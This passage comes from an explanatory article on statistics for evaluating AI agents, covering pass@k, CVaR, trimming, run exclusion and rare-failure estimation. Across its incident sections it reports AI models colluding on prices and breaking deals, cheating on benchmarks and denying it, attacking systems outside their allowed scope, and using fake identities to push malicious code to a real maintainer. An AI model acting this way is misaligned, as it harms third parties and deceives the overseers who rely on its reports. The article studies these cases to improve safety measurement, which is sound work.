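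The new score counts only money, not stock, and this change can matter as much as the choice of average. In the first version, only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than the initial $500 in cash, because successful agents had put their earnings into stock. If that version had scored cash alone, both models' medians would have been no higher than $500.

In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported on a variant in which three recent models ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. That figure isn't comparable with the human estimate, which applies to an agent without such rivals. It also reveals little about single runs, since five runs would have this average if each had about the same balance, or if one had $55,910 and four had nothing. The models also began to coordinate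 their prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. A dollar balance reflects such conduct only through its effect on profit.

### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Many other tests score each run as a success or a failure, and two measures summarise repeated runs of this kind. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If the agent succeeds at task $t$ with probability $p_t$, its runs are independent and there are $T$ tasks, then

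$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^{\,k} .$$

Both equal the average success rate when $k = 1$, and the difference between them grows quickly as $k$ increases. The table assumes that every task has the same success rate.

| Success rate per run | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
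| 97% | 100% | 85.9% | 100% | 73.7% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% | 100% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 3% | 14.1% | 0% | 26.3% | 0% |

An evaluator has to calculate both measures task by task, because agents with the same average success rate can differ widely on them, as the two earlier agents that each averaged 50% did.

An evaluator with a limited number of runs can estimate pass^2 and pass@2 by counting pairs of runs. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, the runs form ten pairs. Six pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%.

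Pass@k scores the best of $k$ runs, while pass^k scores the worst. Pass@k therefore rewards rare luck more than the mean does. This can be reasonable for a coding agent if automatic tests can pick out a correct solution and failed attempts do no harm. It is misleading when failed attempts have consequences. If success means a return of at least 10, agent C from the earlier example succeeds in 97% of runs, and its pass@10 is practically 100%. But if a developer carries out all ten attempts, there is a 26% chance that at least one loses 1,000 points.

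Pass^k penalises rare failures, more strongly as $k$ increases, but it doesn't reflect their size because each run counts only as 0 or 1. For example, an agent D might return 12 in 97% of runs and 9, just below the target, in the rest. Its pass^5 would be 85.9%, the same as C's, even though C's failures are disasters. The average return in the worst of five runs would distinguish them, at about 11.6 for D and −131 for C.

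### Measuring reliability and severity separately

Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's reliability into four dimensions, which they borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently.
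- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety is whether it breaks rules, and how serious the violations are.

The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA sets research tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent acts as a customer service representative and handles requests such as refunds and flight changes. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off random word choice in the models that allowed it, but results varied because small differences in how servers carry out the calculations can change an answer.

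Their measure of consistent outcomes is $(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$, averaged over tasks, where $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The measure separates repeatability from ability, so an evaluator also needs to look at the success rate.

To score safety, a language model reads the record of each run and grades any violation as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If a run contains several violations, only the worst counts. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. An agent with high-severity violations in 3% of runs scores 0.97, and so does one with low-severity violations in 12%. Under these weights, one unauthorised disclosure of customer data counts as much as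 four minor lapses, which may be far too lenient.

Rabanser and colleagues also report a harm score, which is 1 minus the average severity among violating runs only. This score can improve when an agent gets worse. An agent with three high-severity violations in 100 runs has an average severity of 1 and a harm score of 0. If it also commits low-severity violations in 12 other runs, its average severity falls to 0.4 and its harm score rises to 0.6. The combined safety score correctly falls from 0.97 to 0.94.

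The overall reliability score leaves out safety and averages the other three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint, but the safety score itself is still an average over runs.

They found that reliability improved much less than accuracy across models released over 24 months. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every run, which produces a gap between pass@k and pass^k. Agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models find more ways to approach a task.

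Safety improved more clearly, with the newest models breaking far fewer rules on τ-bench. Most remaining violations were of low or medium severity, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. Rabanser and colleagues stress that the rare severe violations can still be unacceptable for some uses. They also warn that the language model grading the violations can make mistakes, and that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do.

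### Discarding runs by reason

Evaluators sometimes exclude runs because of what happened in them. Trimming also removes part of the distribution before averaging, but it selects runs by the rank of their scores. Whether excluding a run distorts the final score depends on how the reason for excluding it relates to the agent's behaviour.

Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier research had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Every agent they compared on both sets was more accurate on the reduced one. The exclusion is easy to defend because the errors predated the agents' attempts and the same tasks were removed for every model.

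A technical fault can justify excluding a run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had two OpenAI models attack a simulated company network. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it could finish. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's other run. Counting that run as a failure would lower the model's success rate from 100% to 92% because of a fault it did not cause. If an agent itself crashes the system it works on, however, the crash should count in its score.

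Cheating is a much harder case. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. By METR's definition, a model cheats if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

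| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

A small calculation explains the order. If an agent succeeds honestly in a share $h$ of its runs on a task and cheats in a share $c$, its success rate is

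$$h, \qquad \frac{h}{1-c} \qquad\text{or}\qquad h + c ,$$

depending on whether the evaluator counts cheating as failure, discards it or counts it as success. The middle value can never fall outside the other two. With one honest success, one honest failure and eight runs with cheating, the three rates are 10%, 50% and 90%.

Evaluators who discard the runs where an agent cheated are assuming it would have succeeded as often in those runs as in its honest ones. This is doubtful if agents cheat when they can't find an honest solution. If evaluators instead count those runs as failures, they are assuming the agent could not have solved the task honestly, and they may underestimate what it can do.

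Discarding runs also removed much of the information. Several long tasks that were especially useful for the estimate had no runs left, which helps explain why the upper end of the interval is almost 900 times the lower end. The usual reason for trimming is to get a steadier estimate, but discarding bad runs did not produce one here.

METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, and it considers its tasks unreliable for measuring values as high as 270 hours. It concluded from other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but said it changed no conclusions because of this review.

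None of the three estimates measures misconduct. Under the standard rule, a run with cheating scores 0, the same as an honest failure, and no run can score lower. The time horizon would be no lower if the model had also damaged the test system or concealed what it did. Readers could not have inferred the cheating and concealment from a time horizon alone, so METR described them separately.

Discarding runs in which a model tried to cheat can remove many runs from an evaluation. AISI found such attempts in 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on its cybersecurity tests and 7.8% of those by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The models often didn't admit the cheating when asked, so an evaluator can't rely on their accounts to decide which runs to exclude.

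### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, some agents in an AISI test took actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, says that seven models were trying to break into simulated networks. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to try to persuade its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

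Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs.

Suppose an evaluator had scored every run for severity, with 0 for no unsanctioned action and higher numbers for worse actions, and summarised the scores with an IQM.

| Runs included | Total | With unsanctioned actions | Dropped at each end | IQM of severity |
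|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 122 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

The IQM would be 0 in every row, whatever severity scores the evaluator gave the ten runs. Mythos 5, which acted against real targets in a fifth of its runs, would have the same score as a model that never did. A 5% trimmed mean of all 122 runs would drop the six highest and six lowest severity scores, so it would keep only the four mildest of the ten runs.

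The plain mean would be above 0 but could still look reassuring. Even if every affected run had the highest grade, the mean would be 10/122, or 0.08, on the 0-to-1 scale that Rabanser and colleagues use. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) call for benchmarks to report tails and severity, and for incident reports to state how much use the incidents arose from. AISI's report does state this, giving the number of runs for the two models, and it describes the worst actions individually.

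The rates of 8% for all runs and 21% for Mythos 5 don't predict how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. The runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort. Errors in some task instructions also made agents believe they couldn't succeed within the intended limits. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks agents could attack but did not explain how they were allowed to use the open internet.

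### Attacks in a simulated internet

AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, again with its filters against cyberattacks off, in a simulation where agents could not reach real targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The model still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

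In the next table, a run scores 1 if the agent completed an out-of-scope attack and 0 otherwise. The number of runs is assumed to be large enough for the trimming fractions to be exact.

| Aggregate | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.292 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 5% trimmed mean | 0.269 | 0.014 | 0 |
| IQM | 0.084 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra attacked in 29.2% of runs. The IQM drops a quarter of the runs at each end, which leaves 4.2 percentage points of those attacks. It averages the remaining half of the runs, so Astra's IQM is 0.042/0.5 = 0.084, less than a third of its true attack rate. The IQM drops all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attacks, so Sol looks as safe as GPT-5.5. An attack rate of 25% would produce the same IQM as no attacks.

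In both cases, AISI reported the number or share of runs with unsanctioned behaviour, not an IQM. The calculations here only show what trimming would have removed. The tests do not show that trimmed or clipped scoring caused the behaviour, because they did not compare models trained with different scoring methods. For the July incident, AISI points to the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task, open internet access and the lack of explicit prohibitions. It also warns that agents in the later test may have noticed that their surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result.

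OpenAI's own tests ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the company's launch announcement for omitting independent findings that cast doubt on the model's good behaviour. Both results can be correct, because a model can behave better on ordinary coding work and worse in a cybersecurity test with its filters off. If OpenAI had averaged severity scores across all tasks in both settings, the coding tasks would have largely determined the mean, even without trimming or capping.

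## Measuring rare disasters with a limited number of runs

AISI's tests contained enough bad runs to show what trimming would have removed. If a test contains no disaster, the choice of aggregate makes no difference. When agent C happens to return 12 in every run, its trimmed mean, plain mean and CVaR are all 12. CVaR gives extra weight to the worst runs in the sample, so it can't account for a disaster that didn't occur in any of them.

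Small tests often miss rare disasters. With C's disaster rate of 3%, the chance that $n$ independent runs contain none is $0.97^n$, which is 86% for five runs, 74% for ten and 4.8% for 100. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, and Vending-Bench ran each model five times. If the disaster rate is 0.1%, even 1,000 runs have a 37% chance of containing no disaster.

### What a clean record shows

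A clean record does put an upper limit on the disaster rate. Suppose $n$ independent runs contain no disaster. The 95% upper limit is the rate $p$ at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\log 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean runs the limit is about 3%, so an agent with C's disaster rate could still have had no disasters in those runs. The approximation is good above about 30 runs. After five clean runs the exact limit is 45%, which rules out very little.

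The rule is standard in drug safety, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. For trials that report no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends first checking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm and then applying the rule. The same check applies to agents. If a grading program reads only an agent's final answer, a thousand clean runs don't show whether the agent deleted files.

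The limit is wrong in up to 5% of cases, and *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) reports an example. A program that chose its actions at random solved none of 256 task instances of one type, although its exact chance of success was 1/70, or 1.43%. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.16%, below the true chance. Another common method, the bootstrap, did worse. It estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, and since none of them succeeded, it produced an interval of zero width.

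The rule also assumes independent runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 customer-service tasks five times each, for a total of 130 runs. If violations came purely from chance within each run, 130 runs with no violations would give a limit of 2.3%. If violations depended entirely on the task, the five repeats would add no information, and 26 tasks with no violations would give a limit of 11%. In AISI's July tests, five models took no unsanctioned action in a combined 44 runs. That is about nine runs per model, so the limit for a typical model would be 28% even if the runs were independent.

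Developers face a related problem when they test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring its own computing resources. They often split the task into steps and test each one from a prepared starting point. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that failed ten times at each of four steps. They ask how many attempts it could make in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress after a failure.

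This result requires that no step ever becomes easier in deployment than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. A shared hidden cause would break that condition. Suppose 3% of deployments have an undetected security hole that makes every step succeed, and steps always fail without it. Each of two steps then has a 3% chance of success, and so does the pair. If the steps were independent, both would succeed at the first try only 0.09% of the time.

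### CVaR from five values

When disasters do appear in a sample, the CVaR estimate depends heavily on how many there are. With 100 runs, the estimated 5% CVaR is the average of the five lowest returns. The table shows what an evaluator would report for agent C, whose true mean is −18.36 and true CVaR is −595.2.

| Disasters in 100 runs | Probability | Mean | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 12 | 12 |
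| 1 | 14.7% | 1.88 | −190.4 |
| 2 | 22.5% | −8.24 | −392.8 |
| 3 | 22.7% | −18.36 | −595.2 |
| 4 | 17.1% | −28.48 | −797.6 |
| 5 or more | 18.2% | −38.6 or lower | −1,000 |

In about one test in five, C has at most one disaster and a positive mean. The CVaR estimate is also too high by about 26 points on average, because a sixth or seventh disaster can't lower it below −1,000, while a shortage of disasters always raises it. To estimate C's CVaR to within 100 points with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 4,600 runs.

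Estimation is easier in this example because all of C's disasters are the same size. If their size varied widely, one run could determine the estimate. Banks face the same difficulty when they backtest expected shortfall.

### Runs needed for industrial targets

Rabanser and colleagues list safety targets from other industries. They say that SIL 4, the strictest level of an international standard for safety equipment, requires a probability of dangerous failure below $10^{-5}$, and that the US aviation regulator aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The next table shows how much testing without a disaster would support such targets at 95% confidence.

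| Limit on the disaster rate | Clean testing needed |
|---|---|
| 3% per run | 99 runs |
| 1% per run | 299 runs |
| 0.1% per run | 2,995 runs |
| $10^{-5}$ per run | About 300,000 runs |
| $10^{-8}$ per mile | About 300 million miles |
| $10^{-9}$ per hour | About 3 billion hours |

The figure per mile comes from an example in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), in which a car company decides that one accident caused by its self-driving car would outweigh the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. To test the aviation target, a thousand copies of a system would have to run continuously for about 340 years. If one disaster occurs during the test, the required length rises from 3 divided by the limit to about 4.7 divided by the limit, which makes the test more than 50% longer.

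Counting clean runs isn't enough to show that a system meets the strictest targets, so safety engineers also use other evidence. US nuclear regulators, for example, model thousands of ways a reactor could fail. Researchers who test agents have developed several methods for getting more information from each run, but each method relies on an assumption to make up for some of the missing runs.

### Making rare conditions common

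Importance sampling, which Greenberg and colleagues used in training, also works for evaluation. Suppose an agent charges a customer twice in half of the runs where a payment service times out, and the service times out in 0.1% of runs. Double charges then occur in 0.05% of runs, so 1,000 ordinary runs would probably contain one or none. If the evaluator makes the service time out in half of the runs, about 250 of 1,000 will contain a double charge. Each of these gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated rate is 250 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.05%. Ordinary testing would need more than 600,000 runs for the same precision.

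In general, if conditions $X$ have probability density $p_0$ in normal use and the evaluator draws them from $p_\theta$, the estimated disaster rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_0(X_i)}{p_\theta(X_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{disaster in run } i\} .$$

Finding a good $p_\theta$ is hard when nobody knows what causes the disasters. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses the cross-entropy method, which simulates many situations, shifts $p_\theta$ towards the most dangerous few per cent, and repeats. This method needs a continuous measure of danger, so that near misses can guide the search before any accident occurs. The paper uses the shortest time to collision during a run.

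Their simulator placed a self-driving car among five others on a 2-kilometre stretch of a Californian motorway. Neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic drove the other cars. The search could change the cars' starting positions, directions and speeds, and how the other drivers behaved. The search learned to box the test car in and to speed up the cars behind it. Dangerous events became 2 to 20 times as frequent as under ordinary sampling.

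The gain in precision was smaller and depended on how rare the event was. For a car steered without cameras, the estimated probability of events that occur about once in 80,000 simulations had a standard error of 8.9 per million with importance sampling and 14.1 per million with ordinary sampling, using 100,000 simulations each. For the most common events in the comparison, with a probability near 0.2%, the two standard errors were almost equal.

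These comparisons don't count the simulations used to learn where to sample. For this car, that search took 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations. With those 500,000 simulations added, ordinary sampling would have had a standard error of about 5 per million, smaller than that of importance sampling. Importance sampling did better for a second car, which steered by camera images and needed only 20,000 simulations for the search. Even with those counted, it had a smaller error than ordinary sampling for the three rarest of the four events compared, though a larger error for the most common one.

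The method's main weakness is that its estimate depends on an accurate $p_0$. If real drivers brake hard ten times as often as the simulated ones, the weights are wrong and so is the estimated accident rate. Importance sampling also becomes unstable when many conditions vary at once. Because it causes failures on purpose, it is suitable for severe disasters only inside a simulation.

### Searching for failures with the help of weaker agents

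The cross-entropy method needs near misses to learn from, but Uesato and colleagues studied agents for which each run recorded only whether a catastrophe had happened. One agent had to keep a simulated humanoid body standing. After training on 300,000 episodes, it fell in about one episode in 110,000. An evaluator who tested it on 300,000 more episodes would still have had a 6 or 7% chance of seeing no fall.

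Their solution uses the agent's own past. Early in training, the agent fails much more often, and often from the same starting positions that remain difficult later. The method

1. records the starting position, the stage of training and the outcome of every training episode;
2. trains a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure;
3. draws many possible starting positions and runs the final agent from the one with the highest prediction;
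4. repeats step 3 until the agent fails.

Across five trained humanoid agents, a targeted search cut the median number of episodes needed to find a fall from 110,000 to 33. In a driving simulator, the median number needed to find a failure dropped from 1,000 to 5. A simpler search, which replayed the starting positions that had caused failures during training, found no failures for one of the humanoid agents.

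An evaluator who has found a failure still doesn't know how often failures happen. Uesato and colleagues estimated the rate by using the predictions for importance sampling. In the humanoid test, getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence took 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for ordinary testing. This 34-fold reduction is much smaller than the 3,100-fold reduction for finding a failure, because a rate estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first.

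The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways similar to earlier versions of it. If training removes the old failures and creates a new kind, the predictor will direct the search to the wrong places. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running ordinary tests, which at most doubles the number of runs. This safeguard works only for failures common enough to appear in ordinary tests.

### Extrapolating from near misses

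Importance sampling and adversarial search both try to produce the failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead forecast them from a test in which the model may never fail. For each query they measure the elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour. A query that gets a harmless answer this time may still have a $p$ of 1%. They convert each $p$ to a score,

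$$\psi = -\log(-\log p) ,$$

and apply the straight-line forecast that Schwarzer and Niekum later trained models to fit, using the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme-value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples, predicts such a line for many distributions.

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 1%, which gives $\psi = -1.53$, and the fitted line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of queries. For 100,000 queries the forecast is $\psi = -0.53$, or a probability of 18%. For ten million queries it is 54%. A developer would learn that some user will probably find a query that works about half the time, although the worst test query worked only 1% of the time.

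Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models that are now outdated. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

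Their work also shows that many low-risk queries can together pose a serious risk, even without one especially dangerous query. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The forecast requires the test queries to come from the same distribution as the queries in deployment, and a line fitted to ten scores is noisy. Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error into chance, curvature of the tail and rare kinds of input missing from the test. Chance usually makes the forecast slightly too high, which is the safer direction, but a missing kind of input makes it too low, possibly by a lot. If one prompt in a hundred million reliably triggers a harmful answer, a test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The scores of ordinary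 prompts may carry no information about these rare prompts.

### Choosing where to spend evaluation calls

Agents often work in steps that an evaluator can restart separately. For example, a language model may answer a question and then review its answer several times. Instead of waiting for a rare situation to arise in complete runs, the evaluator can set up the situation (a particular answer with a particular confidence) and sample what the model does next. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, ask which situations deserve the most calls. Tail-Influence Sampling (TIS)

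1. samples every situation a few times and builds a provisional model of the whole process from this pilot;
2. calculates how much each sampled outcome would shift the estimate of CVaR;
3. measures the spread $\sigma_g$ of these shifts for each situation $g$;
4. divides most of the remaining calls in proportion to $\sigma_g$, spreads a small share evenly and estimates CVaR from the new samples alone.

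With a share $w_g$ of $N$ calls for each situation, the squared error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{w_g} ,$$

which is smallest when $w_g$ is proportional to $\sigma_g$. For two situations with spreads of 9 and 1, an equal split gives 164/N and the best split gives 100/N.

On CliffWalking, a standard grid task in which the agent can fall off a cliff, TIS had a mean squared error 76% lower than complete runs with the same number of calls. Its error was also 41% lower than that of a method that sampled situations according to how often the agent visits them. But when all situations mattered equally, TIS had 4 to 5 times the error of an even split, because the pilot used up calls and gave misleading differences.

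A pilot can also miss a rare disaster entirely. If a disaster follows a situation 1% of the time, 20 pilot samples have an 82% chance of missing it, and TIS may then sample that situation too little. This problem appeared when language models reviewed their answers to exam questions. With six calls per run, TIS did worse than an even split for two of six models. Bourigault and colleagues therefore averaged its shares with shares based on how often the agent visits each situation. This anchored version had less than a tenth of the even split's error for all six models.

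In some cases an evaluator doesn't need a tail-specific method at all. Let $x^*$ be the highest possible return. If the probability of any lower return is below $\alpha$, then the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs contains every imperfect run and some perfect ones, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{E[R] - (1-\alpha)\,x^*}{\alpha} .$$

This is the formula that linked CVaR to the capped mean, with the cap set at $x^*$ so that it changes no return. Agent C meets the condition at 5%, because only 3% of its runs return less than 12. When the condition holds, CVaR rises and falls exactly with the mean, so the calls that best estimate the mean also best estimate CVaR. This applies to any success-or-failure test in which the agent fails less often than $\alpha$. The proof assumes that the estimator represents every possible return exactly.

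The experiments support this. On questions about financial reports, where severe errors were rare, allocation by the mean did at least as well as the tail-based method. On the exam questions, where failures were more common, the tail-based method usually won. Evaluators can use the pilot to tell which case applies by comparing the shares that the two methods would assign.

TIS works only if the evaluator can recreate a situation completely. This is easy for a review prompt containing only the question and the current answer, but much harder for an agent that has spent hours changing files and sending messages. The language-model experiments also used recorded distributions of answers instead of calling a model live.

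### A report on the three agents

A report that uses any of these methods still needs to include the results of the ordinary runs. The next table is a possible report on agents A, B and C after 100 counted runs each. The excluded runs are invented for the example and are in addition to each agent's 100 counted runs.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Untrimmed mean | 10 | 16.85 | −18.36 |
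| CVaR at 5% | 10 | 5 | −595.2 |
| 95% lower limit for CVaR | −586 | −588 | −1,000 |
| Disasters | 0 | 0 | 3, each −1,000 |
| 95% upper limit for disaster rate | 3.0% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Excluded runs | 1: simulator crashed before the agent acted | None | 2: stopped at the time limit |

The gap between the median and the mean reveals B's lucky wins and C's disasters. The lower limit for CVaR assumes that disasters occur at the upper limit of their rate and that each one returns −1,000. For A, a 2.95% disaster rate would put 59% of the worst twentieth of runs at −1,000 and the rest at 10, which averages −586. After 100 perfect runs, the evaluator therefore can't exclude a CVaR almost as bad as the one measured for C. A's runs contain no information about the size of the loss, so the evaluator has to estimate it from knowledge of what the agent could damage.

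A single excluded run can affect the mean as much as all the other runs combined. If agent A had caused the crash and lost 1,000 points by it, its mean would fall from 10 to 0. The report therefore has to include the reason for every exclusion.

Reports that give counts should also explain what was counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results that AI developers have published. An OpenAI figure came from repeated attempts at one task. An Anthropic figure was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times, and a report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. The rule of three would mean something different in each case. A "0%" reported without counts is even harder to interpret, because it could be a rounded number or the result of three runs.

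### Limits instead of rankings

Tail estimates may be too noisy to rank agents, and Uesato and colleagues' data support this objection. They compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. After long ordinary testing, 36 of them had never fallen, so the test could not rank those 36 against each other. Likewise, the ten clean training runs in PuddleWorld could not have been used to rank algorithms by their worst results.

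The usual reply is that agents only need to meet a safety limit and don't have to be ranked by safety. With a hard constraint like that of Rabanser and colleagues, a developer can require a disaster rate below 1%, reject every agent that doesn't meet it, and choose among the rest by mean score. The estimated disaster rates of two safe agents can then overlap without causing a problem.

Even with a limit on the disaster rate, the developer must decide whether to pass an agent when the test is inconclusive. Three disasters in 100 runs don't prove that C's rate exceeds 1%, because an agent with a rate of exactly 1% would have three or more in 8% of tests. If the developer rejects only agents shown to be above the limit, C passes. If the developer instead requires evidence that an agent is below the limit, all three fail after 100 runs, and A and B each need 299 runs without a disaster to pass.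 The second rule is better suited to irreversible harm. With a true disaster rate of 3%, C would pass a 299-run test only about once in 9,000 attempts.

Strict tests also reject many good agents. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that an event with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, is absent from such a test only 22% of the time. A longer test can be fairer. With 2,000 runs and up to 12 disasters allowed, an agent at the 1% limit still passes less than 5% of the time, but an agent at 0.5% passes about 79%. The longer test is acceptable in a simulator, but not where each disaster harms someone.

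Testing many versions and keeping whichever passes also makes a lucky pass more likely. Each version with a disaster rate right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so among 20 such versions the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Retesting the chosen version on fresh runs brings the chance of a lucky pass back to 5% or less.
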